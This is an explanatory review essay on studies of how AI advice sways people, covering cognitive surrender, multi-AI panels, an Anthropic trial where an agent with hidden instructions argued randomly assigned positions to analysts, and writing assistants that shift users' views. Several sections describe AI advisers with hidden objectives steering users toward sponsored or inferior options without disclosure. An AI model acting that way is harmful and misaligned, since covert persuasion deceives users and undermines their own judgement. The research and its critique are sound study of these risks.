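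These results are consistent with each other if expertise protects people mainly by helping them spot errors. An experienced art director would notice if an AI got a book's trim size wrong, but would find less to object to in a competent case for an illustrated cover. The choice of cover is a judgement call, so the AI can argue for either option without saying anything false.

In Shaw and Nave's combined data, the AI's errors hurt performance less among people who enjoy effortful thinking or who scored higher on a short reasoning test, and more among people who said they trusted AI. These are correlations, and the puzzles are ones where it helps to do the kind of checking that people who enjoy effortful thinking like to do.

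### Explanations and conversation

An AI can influence people more by discussing a question than by just stating an answer. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students who saw only one line naming an answer as correct gave up their own correct answer 17% of the time in the last round, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation.

In a conversation, the AI can give reasons, answer objections and be charming, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. Of the AI's tactics, flattery was most strongly associated with success. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so the ability to converse doesn't fully explain the AI's advantage.

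When an AI gives reasons for its advice, people can become more likely to follow it without getting better at judging it. This happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues and, for rejections on subjective grounds, at MIT Solve.

### Advice from several AIs at once

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether this improves decisions. Each of the 260 participants made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and made a final choice.

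The advisers were simple statistical models, not LLMs, though GPT-4o wrote the explanations of their predictions. Each was right on exactly 70% of cases. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more often than any single adviser. The chance that at least two of three are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78,

and the chance that at least three of five are right is about 0.84.

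People gained much less than that. On income, accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three. On dating, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. People with five AIs were not reliably more accurate than people with one on any of the subjects, and on reoffending, the number of AIs made no reliable difference. The models were trained on the same data, so they probably shared many errors. People also had trouble using conflicting advice.

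The level of agreement among the AIs mattered more than the number of AIs. The table shows how often people in the five-AI group switched to the AI majority's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

| How the five AIs split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When people made judgments about reoffending and dating, a single dissenting AI made them much less likely to follow the majority. Some of the extra switching towards unanimous panels was sensible, because the AIs tended to agree on easier cases and were more often right when they agreed. But people also found it hard to reject a wrong answer when all the AIs gave it. In the three-AI group, people whose first answer about income was correct kept it 60% of the time when two of the AIs were wrong, but only 21% of the time when all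 three were.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not reliably change accuracy or how often people followed the advice.

A designer who asks three chatbots to compare two covers should be careful not to treat a unanimous answer as three independent opinions. The chatbots probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share a bias toward one kind of cover, just as these models shared errors.

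### Forming an opinion first

The people in those panels had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Forming an opinion first could protect people's judgement by giving them something to defend, and it makes any disagreement with the AI obvious. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, found that most people moved in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their initial judgement. They often made further changes that the AI had not suggested.

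In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before they had formed their own, and they seem to have relied far less on their own judgement. Whether they asked for the advice or it appeared automatically made little difference. But film trivia and pensions differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. None of these experiments isolated the effect of order by giving everyone the same questions and randomising who answered before seeing the advice.

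Forming an opinion before seeing AI advice probably doesn't protect people much from being swayed if they hold that opinion weakly. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 had all recorded an answer beforehand, and they still abandoned most of the answers they were unsure of. A designer who writes down a price of 40 without thinking about it may be just as easy to sway.

### When following the AI is rational

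The main objection to this research is that following a usually reliable adviser is a good policy, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. An experiment that supplies wrong advice measures the mistakes but not the benefits. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the AI is better than the person.

Their own results support the objection more than the term "surrender" suggests. If the AI is right on a share p of puzzles, the expected accuracy of people who have access to it is

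0.710p + 0.315(1 − p).

The formula gives 45.8%, the score people achieved alone, when p is about 0.36. An AI that is right more often than that would have improved people's results. The AI in the experiment was right about half the time, and people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, more than people who worked alone. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the formula gives 67%.

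The calculation assumes that people would follow the AI to the same extent whatever its reliability. This assumption is doubtful if they get feedback, but reasonable if they don't.

Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI give wrong answers so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation. Deferring to it did make people less accurate, but it may still have been sensible given what they knew. They had no way of knowing that the AI was unusually bad at these questions, and most had probably got useful answers from chatbots before. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. With a better model, asking the AI might have been the best strategy.

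How often following AI advice does harm in ordinary life depends on how often the AI is wrong about the questions people ask it, but the researchers chose the AI's error rate in these experiments.

Trusting a reliable adviser is only rational, however, if people can tell when it stops being reliable. Without feedback, the students followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right. The film participants also became far more confident but less accurate, which would make them less likely to look for a second source. And an AI's reliability on ordinary questions is weak evidence that its advice is reliable when its owner has an interest in the answer, as when a chatbot has instructions to sell particular books.

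### Which findings apply to matters of taste?

When a novelist asks an AI which of two endings is better, nobody can calculate how often the AI must be right for its advice to be worth following. Following it can still be reasonable if the AI's preferences resemble the novelist's.

The findings about doubt and feedback probably apply to matters of taste. Someone without a clear preference is much like someone who doesn't know the answer, since neither has anything to weigh against the AI's suggestion. People usually get no feedback on taste, so experience can't help a novelist the way it helped the students who learned the right answers.

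The need for personal treatment should instead make people more reluctant to follow AI advice. The study of several AIs shows some sign of this, since people who disagreed with a single AI switched to its answer less often on dating (43%) than on income (54%). But they switched least on reoffending (33%), which isn't a matter of taste, so the seriousness of a decision may matter as much as how personal it is.

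When a question has no right answer, people also care about an adviser's reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The researchers had measured each person's values with a questionnaire and used the results to build three AI advisers. One recommended the option the person's values favoured but gave reasons they cared less about. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's values.

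People most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they favoured. It received 40% of the choices, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both their values and their favoured option. People may ask for advice partly to explore an alternative, and may take an alternative more seriously when it comes with reasons they respect. However, the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have preferred the option that counted as the opposite one.

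The preference weakened when people considered giving the advisers new tasks. The share who refused all three advisers also rose with the AI's role, from 12% for consulting to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf. These were hypothetical choices about which AI to use, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone took the advice.

People who are reluctant to hand a personal matter to an AI may still be swayed once they have asked for its opinion. In the e-book experiment, roughly half of the readers took whatever the persuading chatbot promoted, even though a novel is a very personal purchase.

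## Do people notice how much an AI has decided for them?

Most of the e-book readers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored titles reported no steering. They had little reason to look for it, since little depended on which book they chose. Professional analysts should be more likely to notice steering, because they know their methods and have to justify each choice in writing. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this in the trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, in which analysts went with an agent's randomly assigned lean 86% of the time.

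### The farming cooperative

The 50 analysts in the trial worked for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service would be worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the board did not define productivity.

Each analyst received artificial data on the farms, estimated the rise in productivity and wrote a recommendation. The estimate required four decisions, each with two defensible options. For instance, an analyst could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in productivity on farms that enrolled with the change on farms that did not. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as better soil, but assumes that both would otherwise have changed in the same way. Or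 the analyst could compare the farms' productivity directly and adjust for known differences, which avoids that assumption but misses any difference that nobody measured.

Each of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's whole threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

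The analysts worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. A coin flip decided which way the agent leaned on each of the four decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its view at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its view if the evidence clearly went against it.

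The table shows how often analysts went with the lean on each decision. The last column applies the 2f − 1 formula to those shares, so its figures are approximate.

| Decision | The two options | Went with the lean | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% | 80 points |
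| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or direct comparison with adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% | 62 points |

Across all four decisions, the effect was 72 points (95% confidence interval: 60 to 83). Even at the low end, the coin flip determined more than half of the decisions.

新智元 reports that all the analysts passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But KIberblick notes that they were new to agriculture and that almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Someone who knows a causal inference method such as difference-in-differences well may still have no view on whether a farm's success is better measured by the hectare or by its running costs.

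### Changing a view already stated

On 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, however, the analyst had expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, a difference the researchers put at 53 points.

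That number can be compared directly with the 72 points for all decisions. An analyst who has already said they favour option A ends up with A 94% of the time if the agent also leans towards A, and 40% of the time if it leans towards B, so the lean changes the chance of choosing A by about 54 points (rounding accounts for the difference from 53). The effect was therefore smaller, though still large, when analysts stated a view first. Stating a view may not have caused the reduction, since analysts who spoke up early probably already held firmer views. The comparison is also imprecise because it relies on only 38 cases.

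One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before handing it to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. "Okay, let use you recomendation," the analyst replied. It's hard to tell from this whether the analyst was convinced or tired.

### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation to the board. When it leaned towards extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent leaned towards discontinuing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. This means that if the agent's leaning had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

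This is weak evidence either way. With about 25 analysts in each randomly assigned group, 17 points is roughly four people, and a real effect of that size could fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. The estimated effect was 23 points, but that could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

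A smaller effect makes sense at this stage because once an analyst has an estimate of, say, 6%, the board's threshold largely determines the recommendation, leaving the agent little to argue about.

But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, which mostly followed the coin flips. The researchers also tried to predict each analyst's recommendation from the agent's four analytical leans alone. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an analyst could freely decide what to recommend and still choose what the coin flips had made more likely, much like the art director choosing among thirty covers that all show a dark street.

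### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. The analysts could not look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

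In the same survey, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. 新智元 reports that this includes 35% who considered it mostly or entirely theirs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds the 35% to the 52% as if they were separate groups, which looks like a misreading.

Analysts who followed the lean on all four analytical decisions were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who departed from it at least once. Their average confidence was 71 and 73, respectively, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on the result).

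新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who called the result classic subconscious manipulation, but that description doesn't fit the trial well. The agent openly gave its recommendation and reasons in a chat window, and people could have asked for the opposing case at any time. They didn't see the argument the agent would have made if the coin had landed the other way.

The survey answers are also weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence than they appear. The researchers asked why the analysts chose a method, and people naturally answer that question by arguing for the method. An analyst who learned the same argument from a textbook wouldn't usually mention the textbook. Only 15% mentioned the agent's role, but some of the other 85% might have readily acknowledged it if the researchers had asked where the idea came from.

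The 77% has a similar problem, because the number of good arguments for a standard method is limited. An analyst working without AI might well defend difference-in-differences by saying that it removes lasting differences between farms. To know how much the agent added, one would need to count how often analysts who never heard its arguments give the same reasons. The answers that matched the agent's wording almost exactly are harder to explain as independent reasoning.

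Nearly half of those surveyed did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so many recognised that the agent had contributed at least as much as they had. The ownership question was also about the recommendation, which the agent directly influenced least, rather than the choice of productivity measure, which it directly influenced most.

### Control without the means to check it

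Even with these reservations, the analysts' sense of agency in the trial clearly didn't match their actual control. They read the background, approved the code, interpreted the estimate and wrote the report, all of which could easily make them feel they had directed the work. But their control depended on what they would have chosen if the agent had argued for the other side, which they couldn't observe.

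An analyst could accurately remember and honestly report taking the agent's advice without knowing whether it changed the result. The coin flip can show this only for the group as a whole, and nobody in the trial suspected that there had been a coin flip.

This makes people's own reports a poor basis for judging an AI's influence. Turner makes this point about disclosing how much one relied on AI, since a truthful disclosure can leave out most of the influence. Turner worries particularly about an analysis that looks sound but depends on judgement calls its author barely considered. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who checks it for mistakes won't find any, because both options were defensible.

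Deferring did no harm here, since both options were reasonable and Greenfields is fictional. But a real board would be paying for independent judgement, and if it hired ten analysts who all deferred to the same agent, it would get little more than one opinion. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that teams using the same model could produce a false consensus in this way.

### Were the agent's users better off?

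Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Half of them took more than 90 minutes, compared with a median of 65 minutes for the analysts with the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analyses used the agent found serious errors of method or coding in 6 of the 11 done without AI and 3 of the 50 done with the agent.

The comparison was not randomised. Coin flips determined the agent's leans, but according to 新智元, the 11 analysts who worked without AI chose to do so. The gap in errors is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, people who turn down a coding agent might have less practice with modern tools or with this kind of code. The gap could reflect a large benefit from the agent, or a smaller benefit combined with a difference in skill.

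If the benefit is real, it could help explain why users defer to the agent. Whether code contains serious errors is a matter of fact, so users have good reason to rely on code from an agent that reliably avoids them. They may then also rely on the agent to decide what productivity means, even though being good at coding doesn't qualify it to do so.

Agents don't protect everyone from errors, however. In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while they used the same agent to take a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, so they finished less of the test.

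The two findings don't conflict, because Anthropic's trial compared people with an agent to people without one, while Ma and colleagues compared heavy and light users of an agent. An agent could reduce errors on average and still let through some that a careful user would have caught. Nobody randomised how much the 20 professionals delegated, so weaker candidates may have delegated more. But when a test looks nearly complete and contains invalid answers, people have failed to notice outright mistakes, which ought to be easier to notice than a slant.

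### How far the trial carries

The study tested fifty people on one task, which is a small basis for a general claim about experts. The sample was large enough to establish a 72-point effect, but too small to show much about who is most susceptible. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the effect. Expertise could still offer moderate protection that a study this small might not detect.

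The researchers publicly registered their plan only after 17 participants, about a third of the sample, had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking answer, so registering late gives less assurance. This matters more for the borderline results, because it would be difficult to produce a 72-point effect by choosing among analyses.

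The agent also had instructions to take a side and argue for it, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The check with an uninstructed agent showed that ordinary agents have leans too, but they may volunteer them less often or mention the alternative more readily. An agent without such instructions might therefore have a smaller effect than the 72 points measured in the trial.

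Anthropic was studying its own product and had no obvious interest in reporting that customers defer to its agent without saying so, which makes that result somewhat more credible. The comparison of speed and errors does favor the product, and it is the most weakly designed part of the trial.

### People who were content with a worse outcome

Analysts choosing between two defensible methods had no bad result that could have alerted them to the AI's influence. But people can also fail to notice that influence when it leaves them worse off.

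In the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people consulted one of three advisers about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to pick. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one had the same objective and a set of established persuasion techniques. Nonalgorithmic reports that the two advisers with the hidden objective raised the odds of preferring an inferior option five- to eightfold. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points on financial choices and 20 points on emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend.

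Most people still called the two misaligned advisers helpful. On financial choices, 86.8% and 78.9% did, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. On emotional choices, 86.5% and 75.6% did, compared with 87.2%. The ratings fell in most cases, so some people seem to have sensed a problem, but a company that monitored only customer satisfaction could easily miss it.

But people who call an adviser helpful aren't necessarily saying that it was impartial. An adviser can help by clarifying what someone wants and describing three of the options accurately, and still push the wrong one.

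Project Deal, a marketplace where AI agents traded on people's behalf, produced a similar result with prices. Some participants' agents ran Claude Opus, and others ran Claude Haiku, a weaker model that got clearly worse prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance.

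The participants had the same problem as the analysts. The price gap shows up in averages over many deals, but a person who sold a bicycle saw one price and could not know what a stronger agent would have got for it. Some may also have cared more about getting rid of the bicycle than about the money, in which case they judged their deals correctly.

### Creative professionals who say they are in charge

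In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with people who use AI in their own jobs, including 125 creative professionals such as novelists, designers, photographers and musicians. An AI interviewer asked them how AI fits into their work, and later who or what drives the creative decisions. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues noticed that some people described handing over much of the work and then said things like "I make all the decisions". They suspected that these people were deceiving themselves because they wanted to stay in control, and looked for evidence of this in 120 of the interviews.

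#### Counting who does what

Their main method breaks sentences into a subject, a verb and an object. They labelled each common combination as either human agency or AI agency. "I have idea" and "I make decision" count as human, and "I use AI" counts as AI, even though the grammatical subject is a person. For any set of interview passages X,

AI share of X = N_A / (N_A + N_H)

where N_A is the number of AI-labelled combinations in those passages and N_H the number of human-labelled ones. If a group of designers produced 12 AI-labelled combinations and 8 human-labelled ones while describing how they work, the AI share of those descriptions would be 0.6.

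The share was high when people described how they use AI and low when they described who was in charge. A second method showed the same shift, using an embedding model to measure whether each phrase was closer in meaning to the human-labelled or the AI-labelled combinations. Vintar and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what the AI contributed and how people perceive that contribution.

The interview questions can explain the shift without any self-deception. One was "Walk me through how AI fits into your creative process", which would be odd to answer without saying "I use AI" in some form. The other was about who drives the creative decisions, which invites answers about making decisions. A novelist who uses AI only to check commas would answer the first with "I use AI to check my commas" and the second with "I make the decisions". The formula would record a swing from AI agency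 to human agency, though both statements are true.

The label itself is also doubtful, because people can use a tool to carry out their own decisions. An illustrator who says "I use AI to fill in the background" may have decided exactly what belongs there or accepted whatever came up, and the formula counts both as AI agency. Vintar and colleagues acknowledge that this coding forces a binary view onto the process, and that their list of labelled combinations covers only a small part of any one interview.

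#### Asking other professionals

The third method avoids these problems. Nine established creative professionals, nearly all with more than 25 years' experience, read the interviews in or near their own field. They rated the AI's contribution to the ideas and to the authorship out of 100, without seeing the passages where interviewees said who was in charge. On average, they gave the AI 32 for ideas and 24 for authorship, and a quarter of the interviews scored 40 or more for authorship.

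These averages don't suggest widespread self-deception. If an outside expert thinks that about two thirds of the ideas came from the person, that person can reasonably claim to drive the process. The interviewees never rated the AI's share themselves, so the experts' ratings can't be compared with their own. Each field also had only one judge, who interpreted the scale in their own way. The design judge, for example, gave every AI a zero for authorship because an AI can't legally be an author.

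Vintar and colleagues' example of a large discrepancy shows how hard the question is. In the interview, a freelance photographer had to add red bias tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. Photoshop's AI tools did it in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time, but the outside judge gave the AI 90 for both ideas and authorship.

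The AI did most of the labour, but the client had already decided on the tape and the heart, and the picture had to match a real garment, so there was little left for the AI to decide. The photographer rewrote the prompts until the result was right. The photographer also volunteered that, when a job leaves some room, a vaguer prompt is a way "to see what it comes up with", which gives the AI more influence. This discussion of control arguably overlooks the client's role.

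Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support their hypothesis, and even that seems to overstate the support. Showing self-deception would require evidence that people's claims of control are false and that people believe them because they want to. The researchers had no access to the finished works, so they couldn't establish that the claims were false. People might also overrate their own part without any such wish. Research on human collaborators finds that people exaggerate their contributions partly because they remember their own work better than others', and the same could happen with an AI.

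None of this shows that the creative professionals were right. A screenwriter who asks for ten plot ideas, picks one and rewrites it will sincerely report having made the decisions, but an interviewer can't learn which plots the writer would have considered without the list. To find out, researchers would need to run an experiment like the one with the analysts, varying the AI's list at random.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

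A writing assistant can influence people less obviously than an agent that argues its case. It may only suggest an ending for a sentence, which the writer can ignore by continuing to type. A writer who accepts the suggestion has a sentence under their own name that they only partly thought of.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and others wrote without help. Independent judges found that the assistant's slant had affected the opinions in the posts. The writers' own answers in a survey afterwards had also moved towards the assistant's side, which suggests that they hadn't just accepted convenient text.

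Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on a total of 2,582 participants in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). The assistant suggested biased completions while people wrote about contested political and social questions. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias in the suggestions or the effect on their views.

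Attitudes moved more among participants who saw the suggestions while writing than among those who read similar suggestions as fixed text, so exposure to the arguments can't fully explain the change. People may come to believe what they have written partly because they wrote it, though the comparison doesn't establish that.

The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. Similarly, in the e-book experiment, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels.

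The surveys were taken shortly after a writing task, so they don't show how long the new opinions last. They also covered opinions on public questions rather than creative or commercial decisions, such as choosing a book cover or a price. The result still matters for those decisions because people make judgement calls based on their own values and assumptions. A copywriter who pitches the cheaper of two designs with help from an assistant that favours low cost may afterwards find that design more attractive, choose it, and honestly say that the choice reflects their own taste.

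## How does AI use affect trust in the tool and trust between people?

People are poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them, and what they say about trusting AI may be just as poor a guide to whether they will follow its advice. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024, but that people worry about it making important decisions without human supervision. Among employed adults, 44% use it for work and 31% say their job requires it, so using AI is not always a sign of trust.

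AI also affects how much people trust each other. A client who learns that a designer used an image generator to make a cover may think less of the designer, even if the client still likes the cover.

### Preferring a person but following the machine

Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, studied whether disliking AI advice protects people from its influence. In three studies of investment decisions with more than 1,250 people, most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much as human advice did. The pressetext news report *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* likewise states that aversion to AI does not reduce its influence on decisions.

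A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants said whether they preferred an AI or a human adviser, and played an investment game for money with advice from one or the other. The game lasted 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other, and the researchers measured how much participants took the advice into account.

Investment studies have reached different results. University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi in which 3,600 people in the United States saw stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both. People preferred the human forecasts and responded less when AI was involved. The results may differ because people who see one forecast have little besides its label to judge it by, while people who receive advice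 for 30 rounds can get used to it.

A human adviser can also make AI advice more appealing without making it better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a bank, found that human involvement made customers more receptive to AI-based advice, largely as a cue that increased its emotional appeal.

If people's reliance on an adviser depended on trust, a declared conflict of interest should weaken the adviser's influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

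Researchers presented one chatbot as a bank's AI and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice. This warning did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also influenced people's choices, but less than the chatbot did. Either the warning did not make people trust the chatbot less, or it did and they followed the advice anyway.

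### The same guidance under two names

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, compared AI and human advice more directly by giving people the same kind of guidance under different labels. Their 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or AI-generated, and saw a prediction with each one. Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI and others believed they came from humans, but the researchers had made them all up, and half were wrong.

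Each face appeared with correct guidance for some participants and incorrect guidance for others, so anyone who ignored the guidance would match it on about 40 of the 80 faces. On average, participants matched AI guidance on 48.4 faces and human guidance on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Under the 2f − 1 formula for a randomised lean, these figures correspond to effects of about 21 percentage points for AI guidance and 17 for human guidance. Both are far below the 72 points in the trial with professional analysts, where the agent could argue for its position.

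The guidance in Pearson and colleagues' study swayed people roughly as much when it was wrong as when it was right. People agreed with it on 30.3 of 40 faces when it was right and only 17.3 when it was wrong, and Pearson and colleagues conclude from this that people used it strategically. But a gap like this would appear even if nobody had read the guidance. In an earlier study, people judging such faces without guidance were right 67% of the time. At that rate, they would match correct guidance on 26.8 of 40 faces and incorrect guidance on 13.2. The guidance therefore added about 3.5 matches when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong. People's overall accuracy with guidance was 66%, no better than the earlier group's.

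Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, and those with fewer negative views were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. This link was statistically significant among people given AI guidance but not among those given human guidance. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be especially likely to bias people who like it.

That is possible, because anyone who follows guidance that is wrong half the time will make more mistakes. But finding a significant result in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. Positive views of AI, which the questionnaire measured separately, had no reliable link with performance.

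Asking people how much they relied on the guidance did not work well either. Those who said they had always used it matched it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces, about six more than the 43.5 for those who said they had read it but not used it.

### Evidence that trust does matter

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link between trust and reliance. The study asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict before choosing whether to use it or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

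Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more had used its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.18, so trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the verdicts.

#### A contradiction in the figures

The same paper also reports the opposite result. Participants saw either explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, or no real explanation. Within these three groups, the reported correlations between trust and using the AI's verdicts are −0.17, −0.35 and −0.35, which would mean that people who trusted the AI more followed it *less*.

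The reported correlation between trust in the AI and use of its verdicts is 0.425 overall but negative in each of the three groups. This is possible only if the groups differ a lot, for example if one group both trusted the AI and used it much more than the others. But the groups used the AI's verdicts 58%, 52% and 54% of the time, and their levels of trust did not differ reliably. The overall correlation should therefore be close to the average of the three group correlations, about −0.29. Reversing the signs of the group correlations would only bring it to about 0.29, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

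The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two analyses. Warren and colleagues also measured how often people based their decisions on the documents, and found an overall correlation with trust of −0.29. That is exactly the average of the three puzzling figures, so those figures may describe the correlation between trust and the use of evidence. This is a guess, but it fits the participants' comments, such as "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If it is right, the 0.425 figure is still valid.

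Even then, it would not show that trust caused people to follow the AI. People rated their trust after the task, so finding the verdicts convincing might have led them both to use the verdicts more and to trust the AI more.

### How trust can matter in one study and not in another

Warren and colleagues asked about trust in an AI that people had just used, while Musso and Kappes asked which kind of adviser people preferred. A novelist can prefer an editor's opinion to a chatbot's and still think the chatbot's suggestion is good. People's judgement of a particular system they have used should also match their behaviour more closely than a general attitude does.

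People also had different alternatives to following the AI. The fact-checkers could choose to do more research and had documents to read, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Those who distrusted the AI had both a reason and a way to check it. An investor who distrusts a forecast but has no other source may end up using it anyway.

If this is right, trust should affect whether people consult an AI or look for a second source more than it affects what they do with advice they already have. None of these experiments tested that directly, but it would explain why the students who argued with GPT-4.5 could rate an AI as less accurate and still follow it just as often.

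Scepticism would also offer little protection on judgement calls. An art director who distrusts AI can't look up whether the illustrated cover is better than the photographic one.

### What it costs to admit using AI

People also judge each other for using AI. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. The experiments covered supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds.

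*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the University of Arizona's account of the research, reports more than 5,000 participants in total and gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

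These percentages suggest a moderate loss of trust rather than a collapse, but their size depends on where the rating scale starts. If average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 falls from 5 to 4.2, the score drops by 16%, but the drop is 20% when measured from the bottom of the scale, which is 1 and not 0. The percentages also don't account for how much ratings normally vary from person to person, so they can't be compared with the Hedges' g values for creativity.

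Disclosing AI use lowered trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew AI was involved. Even evaluators who often used AI themselves trusted the discloser less. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

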